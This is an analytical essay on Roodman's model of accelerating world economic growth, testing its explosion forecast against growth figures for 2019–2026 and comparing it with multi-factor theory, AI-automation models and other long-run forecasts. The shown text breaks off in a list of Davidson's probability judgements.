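### Shocks without memory

The serial correlation matters for the forecast because the model predicts growth from current output alone. Two economies with an output of $73.6 trillion have identical prospects, even if one has grown by 3% a year for decades and the other by 7%. A century of slow growth affects the forecast only by leaving output lower than it would have been. In 2019 the preferred fit therefore put expected growth at 7.1%, although actual growth was 2.9% and had not reached 7.1% since 1964.

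According to a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, evidently by Roodman, an explicit statistical model allows people to examine its assumptions, such as that successive errors are independent. This assumption fails on the GWP data.

To estimate how far memory could shift the explosion date, suppose that in 2019 the economy was running at 41% of its normal speed (2.9 divided by 7.1), and that the drift and the variance of the noise both slow in that proportion. The explosion then comes when the economy has made 27.8 years of normal progress, the median wait in the preferred fit. How long that takes depends on how quickly the speed returns to normal.

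| Time for half of the shortfall to disappear | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| None (the preferred fit) | 2047 |
| 10 years | 2055 |
| 20 years | 2060 |
| 50 years | 2068 |
| 100 years | 2074 |
| The shortfall never shrinks | 2087 |

These dates are illustrations, since nobody has estimated the half-life from the data here. The date in the last row is five years later than the 2082 from the earlier calculation without noise, because noise delays the median. The result is also sensitive to the starting growth rate. If the shortfall is permanent, starting from the 2010–2019 average of 3.5% gives 2076, while starting from 2% gives 2118.

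Memory can also bring the explosion forward. By 1913, output had been growing by 2.1% a year for four decades, while the preferred parameters implied 1.2% for an economy of that size. The median explosion year from 1913 is 2083 without memory, but 2008 if the extra speed is assumed to be permanent. Recent growth was a poor guide in 1913, because two wars and a depression followed, and growth later fell below the rate the model implied. Assuming that deviations last forever is therefore as hard to defend as assuming that they don't persist at all, although the current slowdown has already lasted several decades.

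Whether the shortfall will fade depends on its cause. Davidson attributes the end of acceleration in the leading economies to the fall in birth rates that began around 1880, after which more output no longer led to more people. If Davidson is right, slow growth comes from a change in the process itself, not from a run of bad luck that the next draws are likely to end. The shortfall could keep widening as long as the change lasts, because the model's expected growth rises with output and actual growth does not. In that case, even the forecast in the last row of the table is too early.

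### A million years near the threshold

The fit that starts in 1 million BCE and uses annual data after 1950 relies most on the noise term, because output starts below the threshold and only random shocks can start a takeoff. About 2% of rollouts ever take off. Roodman offers two explanations for why a takeoff happened despite these odds. Either observers can only find themselves in a history with a takeoff, or the model leaves out the balance between income and population.

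The timing of the takeoffs helps to decide between them. Economies on either side of the threshold tend to move away from it. Their average distance from it, measured in X, doubles about every 34,000 years, so few rollouts stay near it for long.

Of the 2% of rollouts that take off, half explode within about 160,000 years. Only about 1 in 40 million of them takes more than a million years, as actual history did. These odds depend heavily on the estimated rate of depreciation, but such a long wait is also rare in the version with ten-yearly data, where 39% of rollouts take off and roughly 1 in 200 of those takes that long.

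Observer selection can explain why people find themselves in a history with a takeoff, but not why the takeoff came so late, since observers in the model would nearly always live in a history that took off much sooner. A balance between income and population, which the model omits, explains the long period of near-stasis much better. If higher incomes restore the population after each plague, the economy returns to its old level instead of drifting away from it, and it can stay there for a very long time.

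Roodman also studied growth models with several variables, which can represent this balance, but his versions had no randomness. He left adding noise for later work because it was technically daunting.

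## The forecast against world growth since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so later growth did not affect the model's parameters and is a fair test of it. Roodman used IMF growth rates for the last years of the series, and IMF rates also extend it beyond 2019. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, gives growth for 2020 to 2024. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the IMF's October outlook, as reported in Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

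| Year | World growth | Output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Model's median forecast from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 73.6 | |
| 2020 | −2.7% | 71.7 | 78.7 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 76.5 | 84.2 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 82.0 | 97.4 |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 84.8 | 105 |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 87.7 | 114 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 90.4 | 124 |

The last two columns are new calculations that do not appear in Roodman's paper. They use the preferred fit's parameters without re-estimating them.

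World output grew by 19% between 2019 and 2025, or 3.0% a year. The median forecast was growth of 55%, or 7.6% a year. The world economy in 2026 is about as large as the median forecast for 2022.

### How surprising the shortfall is

The transformed variable X, divided by the parameter a, was 651 in 2019. The preferred fit predicted that it would fall by an average of 22.8 a year, to 514 by 2025, with a standard deviation of 84. It fell only to 591, which is 0.9 standard deviations above the predicted value. That puts output in 2025 at the 18th percentile of the predicted distribution. If the IMF's forecast for 2026 is right, output that year will be at the 16th percentile.

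The shortfall is therefore unremarkable under the model, whose forecast range is very wide. The 5th percentile of the forecast for 2025 is $72 trillion, less than the world produced in 2019, so even six years without growth would have ended just inside the range that covers 90% of rollouts. The 2020 recession hardly stands out either, because under these parameters a fall of 2.7% or more should happen about once every five or six years.

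The model passes this test mainly because its noise is too large. If its yearly noise were 1.4 percentage points, as in actual growth since 1950, the same shortfall would be roughly eight standard deviations.

Comparing the model with a rival forecast is more informative. A simple rival in 2019 would have assumed that growth would continue at its 2010–2019 average of 3.5% a year, with independent yearly swings of 1.4 percentage points. The probability density at 2025's actual output is about eight times as high under that forecast as under Roodman's model. This is real evidence for steady growth, though someone who started out confident in Roodman's model could reasonably still believe it.

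### Restarting from the latest figures

The median wait until the explosion is X/a divided by 23.45. Starting from the 2025 level of output, the wait is 591/23.45, or 25.2 years, so the median date is late 2050. Starting from the level forecast for 2026, the wait is 24.8 years and the median date is in 2051. With the parameters fixed, 90% of rollouts from 2026 explode between 2044 and 2062.

Seven years of ordinary growth have therefore delayed the median explosion date by four years, about half of its standard error. The wait until the explosion is proportional to Y^(−B), so growth of 3% a year shortens it by 0.55 × 3%, or about 1.6%, each year. For a wait of 25 years, that is about five months, so the explosion date moves about seven months later with each year that passes. It would stay the same only if the economy grew by about 7.3% a year.

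Because the model's forecasts depend only on current gross world product, restarting it from a later date can also hide a failure. If gross world product grew by 3% a year until 2100, the same parameters would then put the median explosion date only seven and a half years away, even though the original forecast would have failed badly.

### The receding date

Refitting the model does take slow growth into account, and it can delay the forecast explosion by years. When Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. With data to 2019, it was 2047. Over those 19 years, the forecast explosion came only three years closer, from 31 years away to 28.

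Fitting the model to De Long's series, with data ending in 2000, gave a median explosion date of 2022. This is the only one of the three dates that has passed, and output reached $79 trillion without exploding. The miss is limited evidence against the model, because 2022 was only a median and Roodman had reasons to reject De Long's series.

Of the sixteen years between the median dates of 2031 and 2047, about ten come from the change in the parameters, including a lower B, and about six from slow growth after 2000. This split is based on a run that starts from output in 2000 but uses the parameters estimated with data to 2019, which gives a median of 2041. The restarted date of 2051 includes only the delay from slow growth. A full refit with data to 2026 would probably give a later date, although one more observation may not change the parameters much.

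Applying the preferred parameters to earlier years shows when the date began to recede:

| Starting year | Median wait (years) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 118 | 2068 |
| 1960 | 92 | 2052 |
| 1970 | 70 | 2040 |
| 1980 | 57 | 2037 |
| 1990 | 48 | 2038 |
| 2000 | 41 | 2041 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2043 |
| 2019 | 28 | 2047 |
| 2026 | 25 | 2051 |

During the postwar boom, the predicted explosion date moved 31 years closer to the present. It has receded by 14 years since 1980, mostly before the pandemic. Growth in the 2020s therefore continues an established pattern and is harder to dismiss as the effect of a single shock.

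### AI and measured growth

Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a great increase in output, so an AI-driven acceleration is the obvious way for the pattern to reverse. So far, AI has affected world growth mainly through investment. In January 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.3% for the year and said technology spending, including on AI, was helping to offset trade disruption. A war in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices. The IMF cut its forecast to 3.1% in April and 3.0% in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), then raised it to 3.1% in October. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that oil was by then above $100 a barrel, but strong AI investment was making up for the damage.

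Building a data centre adds to output in the year it happens. It raises growth for longer only if AI then helps the economy produce more with the same labour and equipment. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a Chinese report on the October outlook, relays the IMF's view that AI currently boosts demand and that its effect on productivity growth remains to be seen.

The boost is also concentrated in a few countries. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. South Korea, a major chip exporter, has benefited a great deal. The IMF raised its forecast for the country's 2026 growth from 1.9% in April to 3.3% in October, despite the energy shock.

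World growth has not accelerated. The IMF's 3.1% forecast for 2026 is below the 3.5% average of 2010–2019, and in April the IMF also expected 3.1% growth in 2031. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, reports that the World Bank forecasts only 2.5% for 2026, the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly 20 years. Much of the gap between the two forecasts arises because the World Bank weights countries by market exchange rates, which gives more weight to rich, slow-growing economies. On that basis, the IMF's April forecast for 2026 was 2.6%. Growth in 2026 would probably be lower without AI, but AI has not lifted it above its earlier rate.

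### What to look for by 2035

The preferred fit implies expected growth of about 8% a year at the 2026 level of output, and a higher rate as output rises. The table shows how well the model's forecast would match different growth rates from 2026 to 2035, again with fixed parameters.

| Average growth, 2026–2035 | Output in 2035 (trillions) | Predicted quantile, from 2026 | Predicted quantile, from 2019 | Median explosion year, restarted from 2035 |
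|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $108 | 6% | 4% | 2057 |
| 3% | $118 | 9% | 5% | 2056 |
| 4% | $129 | 14% | 7% | 2055 |
| 6% | $153 | 25% | 12% | 2054 |
| 9.4% | $203 | 50% | 23% | 2051 |

If output grows 3% a year, in 2035 it would be at the 5th percentile of the 2019 forecast, a conventional threshold for doubting a model. A clear rejection would take longer because the model is noisy. At the same growth rate, output would not fall into the lowest 1% of the forecast until the mid-2040s, shortly before the forecast's median explosion date.

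A rival forecast of 3% growth a year from 2026, with yearly swings of 1.4 percentage points, again gives a sharper test. If growth averages 3%, the probability density of that outcome will be about 20 times as high under the rival forecast as under Roodman's model. Together with the evidence from 2019 to 2025, this would count strongly against the model. Average growth below 3% would also favour the steady-growth forecast, while an average of 4% would be weak evidence either way.

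An average of 6% or more would be strong evidence of accelerating growth. Output would exceed $150 trillion, about six standard deviations above the steady forecast but well within the model's range. Growth has not been that fast over any nine-year period in Roodman's series, and it averaged only a little over 5% even in the best years of the postwar boom.

One year of fast growth would not be enough to show acceleration. Output grew 6.7% in 2021, but it had fallen 2.7% the year before, so growth averaged 1.9% over the two years. The timing of any acceleration also matters, because growth in the model rises gradually with output, reaching about 12% a year by 2035 on the median path. If growth instead stayed near 3% until 2033 and then jumped to 10%, the nine-year average would be only 4.5%. Such a jump would be strong evidence of acceleration, but it would fit Hanson's sequence of separate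 growth phases at least as well as Roodman's equation.

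## The economic theory behind the model and the meaning of infinite output

The GWP equation treats output as a single quantity that feeds its own growth. Roodman derives it from a model with several inputs, similar in form to the one Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published in the 1950s, which is still the standard starting point for growth theory. Unlike the economy in Solow and Swan's model, Roodman's almost never settles into steady growth.

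### An economy that produces its own inputs

In the multi-factor model, the world makes output Y from technology A, capital K, population P, skills H and natural resources R:

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

The exponents on all inputs except technology add up to 1, so doubling all those inputs doubles output. Doubling technology also doubles output, because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas two farmers cannot both plough the same field. Roodman initially holds natural resources fixed at 1.

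The other four inputs grow when people reinvest output in them and shrink through depreciation. For capital and technology, the equations are

dK/dt = 0.25 · Y − 0.03 · K

dA/dt = 0.025 · A^φ · Y − 0.001 · A

The exponent φ measures returns to research. Each advance makes the next one easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Population and skills follow similar equations.

| Input | Share of output invested in it | Loss per year | Exponent on technology |
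|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 20% | 2% | −0.1 |
| Skills | 4% | 2% | 0.1 |

The shares roughly match world spending on research, investment, health and education, with health spending doubled to cover food and other necessities. The exponents for population and skills represent parents having fewer children and educating them more as technology advances. Roodman chose the size of these exponents arbitrarily.

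Roodman's plain-language article uses a simpler example to show why such an economy accelerates. The economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment increases each input by the amount of output, so every input doubles. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The next generation can therefore add four units to each input instead of one, which triples each input and raises output ninefold.

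| Generation | Each input | Output | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9 times |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49 times |

If technology stayed at 1, output would be 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

### Why steady growth needs an outside source

Suppose that the economy in the first table grew steadily, with output and every input each growing at a constant rate. Capital's growth rate is 0.25 · Y/K − 0.03, which is constant only if capital grows as fast as output. The same holds for population and skills, apart from two small effects of technology that cancel out. With exponents of 0.3 each, these three inputs account for nine tenths of output growth. Technology has to supply the remaining tenth:

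growth of A = 0.1 × growth of Y

But technology's own growth rate is 0.025 · Y/A^1.5 − 0.001, which is constant only if

growth of A = 0.67 × growth of Y

Unless φ is exactly −9, both conditions can hold only if growth is zero, and nothing in the model pushes φ towards that value. Roodman uses matrices to prove the general result that when every input responds to output, constant positive growth is impossible except by numerical coincidence. Zero growth is possible, but for any φ above −9 it is unstable, so a small push sends the economy towards explosion or decay.

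Solow avoided this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Suppose technology grows by 0.5% a year and population by 1%, while capital and skills keep pace with output. Ignoring the small effect of technology on education, output growth g is then

g = 0.5% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.6 × g

which gives 2%. This growth is also stable. If a windfall adds 10% to capital and skills, output rises by only about 6%, which is too little to maintain the larger stocks, and the economy drifts back to its path. In Roodman's version, 10% more of every input, including technology, adds about 20% to output.

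Roodman therefore argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth, which Solow had to assume. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, proposed in 2003 that population growth was the ultimate source of steady growth. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly constant rate. The proof still allows long periods of nearly steady growth, because an economy whose feedback is only just strong enough to cause an explosion accelerates very slowly.

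### Takeoff and decay from nearly the same start

To show the instability, Roodman simulated this economy twice in steps of about ten minutes. Population started at 1 in both runs. The other three inputs started at 0.03117 in one run and at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, in the other. With the higher value, population falls at first because the economy cannot support it, and after about 500 years little is changing. Growth then becomes noticeable, and within a few centuries output reaches infinity. With the lower value, depreciation dominates and the economy decays.

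Roodman chose the higher value so that the explosion would come around 1800. The takeoff resembles history in shape, but the long stagnation before it depends on a starting point very close to the dividing line. With these parameters, any departure from that line doubles about every 215 years, so ten thousand years of stagnation would require a start within roughly one part in 10^14 of it. Allowing population to respond to income therefore does not, by itself, explain why humanity stagnated for so long.

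### From four inputs to one

The simulations also show all the inputs exploding together. Once one input heads for infinity, it raises output, which raises the other inputs, and depreciation becomes too slow to matter. The system then behaves increasingly like the one-variable GWP equation.

A simplified version shows why. Combine capital, population and skills into one quantity N and ignore natural resources, so that Y = A · N. Reinvestment adds an amount proportional to Y to N, and an amount proportional to A^φ · Y to technology. Then:

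- N grows at a percentage rate proportional to Y/N, which equals A.
- For each unit added to N, technology gains an amount proportional to A^φ, so at high levels N is proportional to A^(1−φ).
- Output is A · N, so it is proportional to A^(2−φ).

The growth rate is thus proportional to A, and so to Y^(1/(2 − φ)). This is the superexponential equation with B = 1/(2 − φ). In the doubling example φ is zero, so B is 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from historical data.

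The relation also works in reverse, so an estimate of B implies a value for φ. Roodman uses a slightly different formula, based on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that links the inputs, which measures how strongly the fastest-growing mix of them reinforces itself:

φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

Roodman's formula gives 0.20 for the preferred fit, with a standard error of 0.18, and the derivation above gives 0.19. The two formulas match at B = 0.5 and diverge as B moves away from that value, because Roodman's is an approximation. His other three samples give values between −0.31 and 0.47. He concludes that returns to research have been roughly constant over the long run, meaning that a given amount of spending adds about as much to the level of technology as it used to.

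### Ideas that get harder to find

Recent evidence on research looks much worse. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared US research effort with productivity growth from 1930 to 2015. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, and their comparison implies a φ of about −2.1. Roodman's model treats output, rather than researchers, as the input to research, so he divided spending by consumer prices instead. Because wages have risen faster than prices, this change makes research effort appear to have grown more for the same result, and φ falls to −3.0.

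Growth can accelerate even if φ is −3. Bloom and co-authors measure the percentage growth in productivity per unit of research, which can fall while total growth accelerates if the number of units rises faster. The table shows what happens when technology doubles near the explosion in the simplified model.

| | φ = 0.2 | φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth per dollar of research | Falls by 43% | Falls by 94% |
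| Increase in output | 3.5 times | 32 times |
| Growth rate | Doubles | Doubles |
| Implied B | 0.56 | 0.20 |

In both columns ideas get harder to find, but the larger economy spends enough on research to more than make up for it. The columns differ in how fast growth accelerates. Starting from the actual 2019 growth rate of 2.9%, the one-variable equation without noise explodes in 2082 if B is 0.55, but not until around 2190 if B is 0.2.

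The historical estimate of 0.2 is inferred from total output, without any data on research. The estimate of −3 uses research spending directly, though for only one country and 85 years. The second is more relevant to a forecast of this century. It also determines whether falling birth rates can stop the explosion.

### The missing link from output to people

In the model, higher output produces more people, who then produce more output. This assumption was reasonable for most of history, since more food meant that more children survived. But rich societies have had fewer children, even though they could afford more. Between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, world fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman to 2.47, while output per person roughly quadrupled.

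Roodman's parameters include only a weak version of this change. With an exponent of −0.1, technology has to improve about a thousandfold to halve the population growth, not counting deaths, that a given amount of output supports. Population therefore still explodes along with everything else.

Without this link, the economy can still explode if the remaining feedback is strong enough. Suppose output rises by 1%. If capital, population and skills all respond in proportion, they raise output by a further 0.9%, and technology adds 1/(1 − φ) percent. If the total is above 1%, growth more than sustains itself and the economy can explode. If population does not respond, capital and skills add only 0.6%.

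| Returns to research (φ) | Feedback if every input responds | Feedback if population does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| −0.5 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| −3 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Falling birth rates are therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. With φ at 0.2 or −0.5, capital, skills and technology can produce one even if population is constant. Birth rates become decisive only if φ is below about −1.5, which recent US data suggest it is. With φ at −3, and if population does not respond to output, output eventually grows at twice the rate of population and stops growing when population does. At the 2026 population growth rate of 0.83%, output would grow by about 1.7% a year.

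The objection is strong because both of its conditions seem to hold today. It also explains why the equation could fit ten thousand years of history and then fail, since population responded to output for most of that time.

### Machines in place of people

If AI lets computers and robots do people's work, the labour supply can again grow with the economy, because output can be used to build more of these machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" in this way, which typically speeds up growth. In the table above, fully replacing human labour moves the economy from the right-hand column back to the middle one. With φ at −3, this raises feedback from 0.85 to 1.15, which is enough for a slow explosion.

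This reply relies on Roodman's production function, in which more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. With infinitely many machines and a fixed number of workers, output would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. They call the slowest tasks weak links. If machines perform some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

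(1 / (1 − share))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where the share is those tasks' part of total costs. The elasticity σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Roodman's production function corresponds to σ = 1, where the gain is infinite, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by just under 1%. Automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise it by about 19%.

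Computers are the obvious precedent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not raise long-run growth either. US income per person grew by about 2% a year over the 150 years in which they arrived, according to Jones's essay as recounted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

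The 19% is the effect of a single change, but automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback under two assumptions. If machines keep improving as they have across US private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always require people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at those tasks.

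In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, weak links delay the explosion without preventing it. They also calculate the date from a one-variable equation of the same form as Roodman's, using the same strength of feedback and the same initial growth. Output explodes after 23 years in this equation, compared with about 40 in the full model. An equation with only total output can therefore give a date that is much too early, even if an explosion is coming.

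Jones and Tonetti's slow case depends on a shaky measurement. To estimate past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each period. They infer from the answers that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If true automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 points. They caution in the draft, dated March 2026, that their numbers may change.

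Others expect the remaining tasks to be automated much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections. Even a 10,000-fold increase in world output would mean growth of only about 12% a year if it were spread evenly over 80 years. But they think the gap between the first economically important AI and full automation is unlikely to be long enough to keep growth that slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

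Both sides accept that output can explode in these models once machines can do everything. They disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks and whether some will always need people. GWP data are not enough to answer either question, because machines have never come close to replacing all human labour.

### What fails before output reaches infinity

Solow once joked that growing past any bound eventually is quite different from doing so before Christmas. Roodman accepts that output cannot become infinite and asks which omissions from the model become important as growth speeds up.

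The equation ignores delay by treating discovery and investment as continuous, with each gain immediately available for further growth. In the doubling example, output takes a generation to turn into new inputs, and after one generation it has quadrupled. If reinvestment were continuous, the same economy would reach infinite output within that first generation. Delays of fixed length therefore keep output finite, though by the fourth generation in the example it is still more than three million times its starting level. Roodman thinks the continuous approximation may work when growth is 1% a year but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour.

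The model also fixes the share of output that goes to each input. In a real growth explosion, people would presumably change how much they consume, invest and spend on research, and might act to slow growth if it became dangerous. Assuming fixed shares causes little error in an economy that settles down, since conditions stay similar, but the assumption becomes less plausible the more the economy changes.

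Finally, production needs energy and materials. The flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits output on this planet, and production uses up some of the resources it draws on. In the simulations so far, the fixed stock of natural resources only slows growth, because with an exponent of 0.1, other inputs can easily make up for a shortage.

### When explosion turns into collapse

Roodman added depletion by letting natural resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production uses them up:

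dR/dt = 0.001 · R − 0.01 · Y

The other parameters and the starting values match those of the run that explodes around 1800. At first output is so small that resources accumulate, and the extra resources make the takeoff happen about a thousand years earlier. Once output exceeds a tenth of the resource stock, depletion outpaces renewal. Resources then plunge, and output falls to zero with them.

The collapse is sudden because output depends only weakly on natural resources. With an exponent of 0.1, losing 99.9% of them only halves output if the other inputs stay the same, and those inputs are growing explosively. Production therefore keeps consuming resources at a high rate until almost nothing is left.

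Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to shortages. The depletion rate is also an assumption, and the simulated economy cannot switch to cleaner energy or recycle. But the run shows that growth can accelerate throughout a model's early history without output ever becoming infinite. A simpler model's forecast of infinite output is therefore a poor reason to reject every theory of accelerating growth.

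### Does the evidence show instability?

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette argue that a singularity in a model signals an approaching change of regime rather than a real infinity. Roodman similarly reads the infinite forecasts as a sign that the human system tends to diverge, and that output might soar, plunge or do one after the other. Environmental damage, war, pandemics or AI could cause a collapse.

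The fit gives some support to the upward half of this reading because it rejects constant growth, but the slow growth since 1960 counts against continued acceleration.

The fit provides almost no support for the downward half of the theory, in which economies shrink. In the fitted equation, an economy tends to shrink only when its output is below a threshold, and the estimated threshold in all four samples is a tiny fraction of today's output.

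| Data | Threshold (millions of dollars a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 77 | 25 |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 45 | 27 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 1,158 | 688 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 69 | 425 |

In the preferred fit, the standard error is six times the estimate, so the data do not establish that a threshold exists. The estimate is clearly above zero only in the first sample. An explosion from today's output is practically certain under the fitted equation, so Roodman's wide range of possible futures does not come from that equation.

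The possibility of collapse comes from the multi-factor theory, whose resource equation Roodman never estimated. The theory's more general instability also depends on every input responding strongly enough to output, and falling birth rates have put that in doubt. Environmental damage or war could still cause a collapse, but the GWP series contains no collapse that could help estimate the risk, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The largest fall between two observations in the series is 4%, from 1300 to 1400, the century of the Black Death.

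## How much weight the forecast deserves beside other forecasts

### The case for an outside view

An inside view is an estimate built from the details of a case, and an outside view is one built from the record of similar cases. A family planning a new kitchen takes an inside view if it lists the jobs and adds up the days, and an outside view if it asks how long similar kitchens took other families. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that forecasters make too little use of the record of similar cases.

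For Roodman, the inside view of the world economy is the conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He hopes that the disagreement between this forecast and his model will improve both, rather than that his model will replace the forecast. He thinks his model leaves out too much history to be realistic, and that the conventional forecast doesn't account for how much growth rates have changed in the past.

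The world economy has no precedent but its own past, so an outside view depends on which part of that past the forecaster uses. In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman warns against taking the inside-outside distinction too seriously, since Hanson's growth phases and even the growth of bacteria could count as outside views. The last hundred years of economic growth, which most long-range forecasters use, could also count as one.

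### Forecasts from the last century

Estimates of the damage from climate change need growth forecasts that reach a century or more ahead. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, forecast output per person from up to 118 years of data on 113 countries. They assume that growth over the past century is a useful guide to growth over the next.

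They first remove booms and recessions by fitting a straight line and a set of slow waves to the logarithm of each country's output per person. This keeps only movements that last longer than about 15 years and reduces each country's 118 annual figures to 17 numbers. They then split each country's level into a worldwide component and a gap from it. Growth in the worldwide component can stay high or low for decades, and half of a gap typically takes between 78 and 502 years to disappear. According to Davidson, forecasts of this type put average growth to 2100 at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

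Experts give almost the same answer. In a 2018 study that Davidson summarizes, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus asked economists for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth in output per person to 2100. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. The 10th to 90th percentile range is 0.6% to about 3.5%, which would make people in 2100 between 1.6 and 16 times as rich as in 2019. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. But the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, and were not asked directly about explosive growth of more than 30% a year.

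Growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations above the average in the statistical forecasts. That figure deserves as little trust as Roodman's 10^(−69), because these models assume that growth fluctuates around a constant long-run average and so practically exclude an explosion whatever the data. Roodman's equation has the opposite defect, since it cannot represent acceleration that later levels off.

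### How the choice of period changes the answer

These forecasts could differ because of their equations or their data. Davidson separated the two effects by fitting Roodman's equation to shorter and shorter parts of the GWP series.

| Start of the data | What Roodman's equation then implies |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1300 CE | More than a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
| 1600 or 1800 | Explosive growth eventually, but probably after 2100 |
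| 1950 | Growth slows and output levels off |

The same equation predicts an explosion or a plateau depending on where the data start. Recent figures come from a world with low birth rates, like the one economists want to forecast. Older figures are much less accurate, but they contain the only examples of large, lasting changes in the growth rate.

Davidson also built a compromise, the growth-multiplier model. It divides history into periods in which GWP grows by 60% and calculates the ratio of each period's growth rate to that of the period before. To forecast, it starts from the recent growth rate and repeatedly multiplies it by one of these ratios, drawn at random. For example, if growth is 3% and the ratio is 1.4, growth in the next period is 4.2%. Recent ratios are more likely to be drawn than old ones. Going back in time, a ratio's weight falls by a tenth each time GWP halves.

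This model's median date for explosive growth is 2093, compared with 2043 or 2044 for Roodman's. This model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes. Its median is later mostly because, unlike Roodman's model, it lets a period of slow growth lower all later growth. Davidson suspects that the truth lies between these extremes.

| Forecast | Evidence | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
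|---|---|---|
| Roodman's preferred fit | GWP since 10,000 BCE | Over 99% |
| Davidson's growth-multiplier model | The same, with more weight on recent data | Slightly over 50% |
| Müller and colleagues | 113 countries since 1900 | Almost zero |
| The 2018 survey | Expert judgement | Probably under 1% |

### One world and one history

Roodman's model is fitted to the history of one world, so it can't be tested on others in the way that a rule fitted to fifty completed kitchen renovations can be tested on fifty more. His 35 observations are successive steps along a single path, each starting where the last one ended. They can show that one equation describes that path tolerably well, but not that the same law operated in 4000 BCE and in 1900, or that it still operates now.

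Roodman calculates the standard error of B, 0.05, on the assumption that B never changed, so its small size is not evidence that acceleration has continued. If acceleration ended for good in 1960, only the last six observations could show it. The rejection of exponential growth is not evidence of continued acceleration either, since the test would also reject it if growth had accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

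Separate regions could in principle provide more histories, since the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact before 1500. Roodman considered this but found the data inadequate. Eurasia accounts for so much of the world total that its series would give nearly the same result. For the Americas, the main source has only seven population estimates before European contact, four of them for 5000 BCE or earlier.

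Davidson recounts a cruder comparison by Kremer of five places that were isolated from one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island north-east of Tasmania. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population when the isolation began, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is some evidence that more people produce more ideas, although Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. But a ranking of five places cannot show whether B is 0.2 or 1, or whether growth still accelerates with size.

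### The model in arguments about AI

Open Philanthropy studied long-run growth partly to judge how soon AI might transform the economy. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson's short introduction to his study, presents the study as building on Roodman's work. However, Davidson mainly uses the feedback loop behind Roodman's model rather than the date it forecasts, and argues that AI could restore the loop that falling birth rates broke.

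Davidson's own probability of explosive growth by 2100 is the product of three judgements:

- about 45% that by 2080 AI will be able to do any task a skilled person can do remotely
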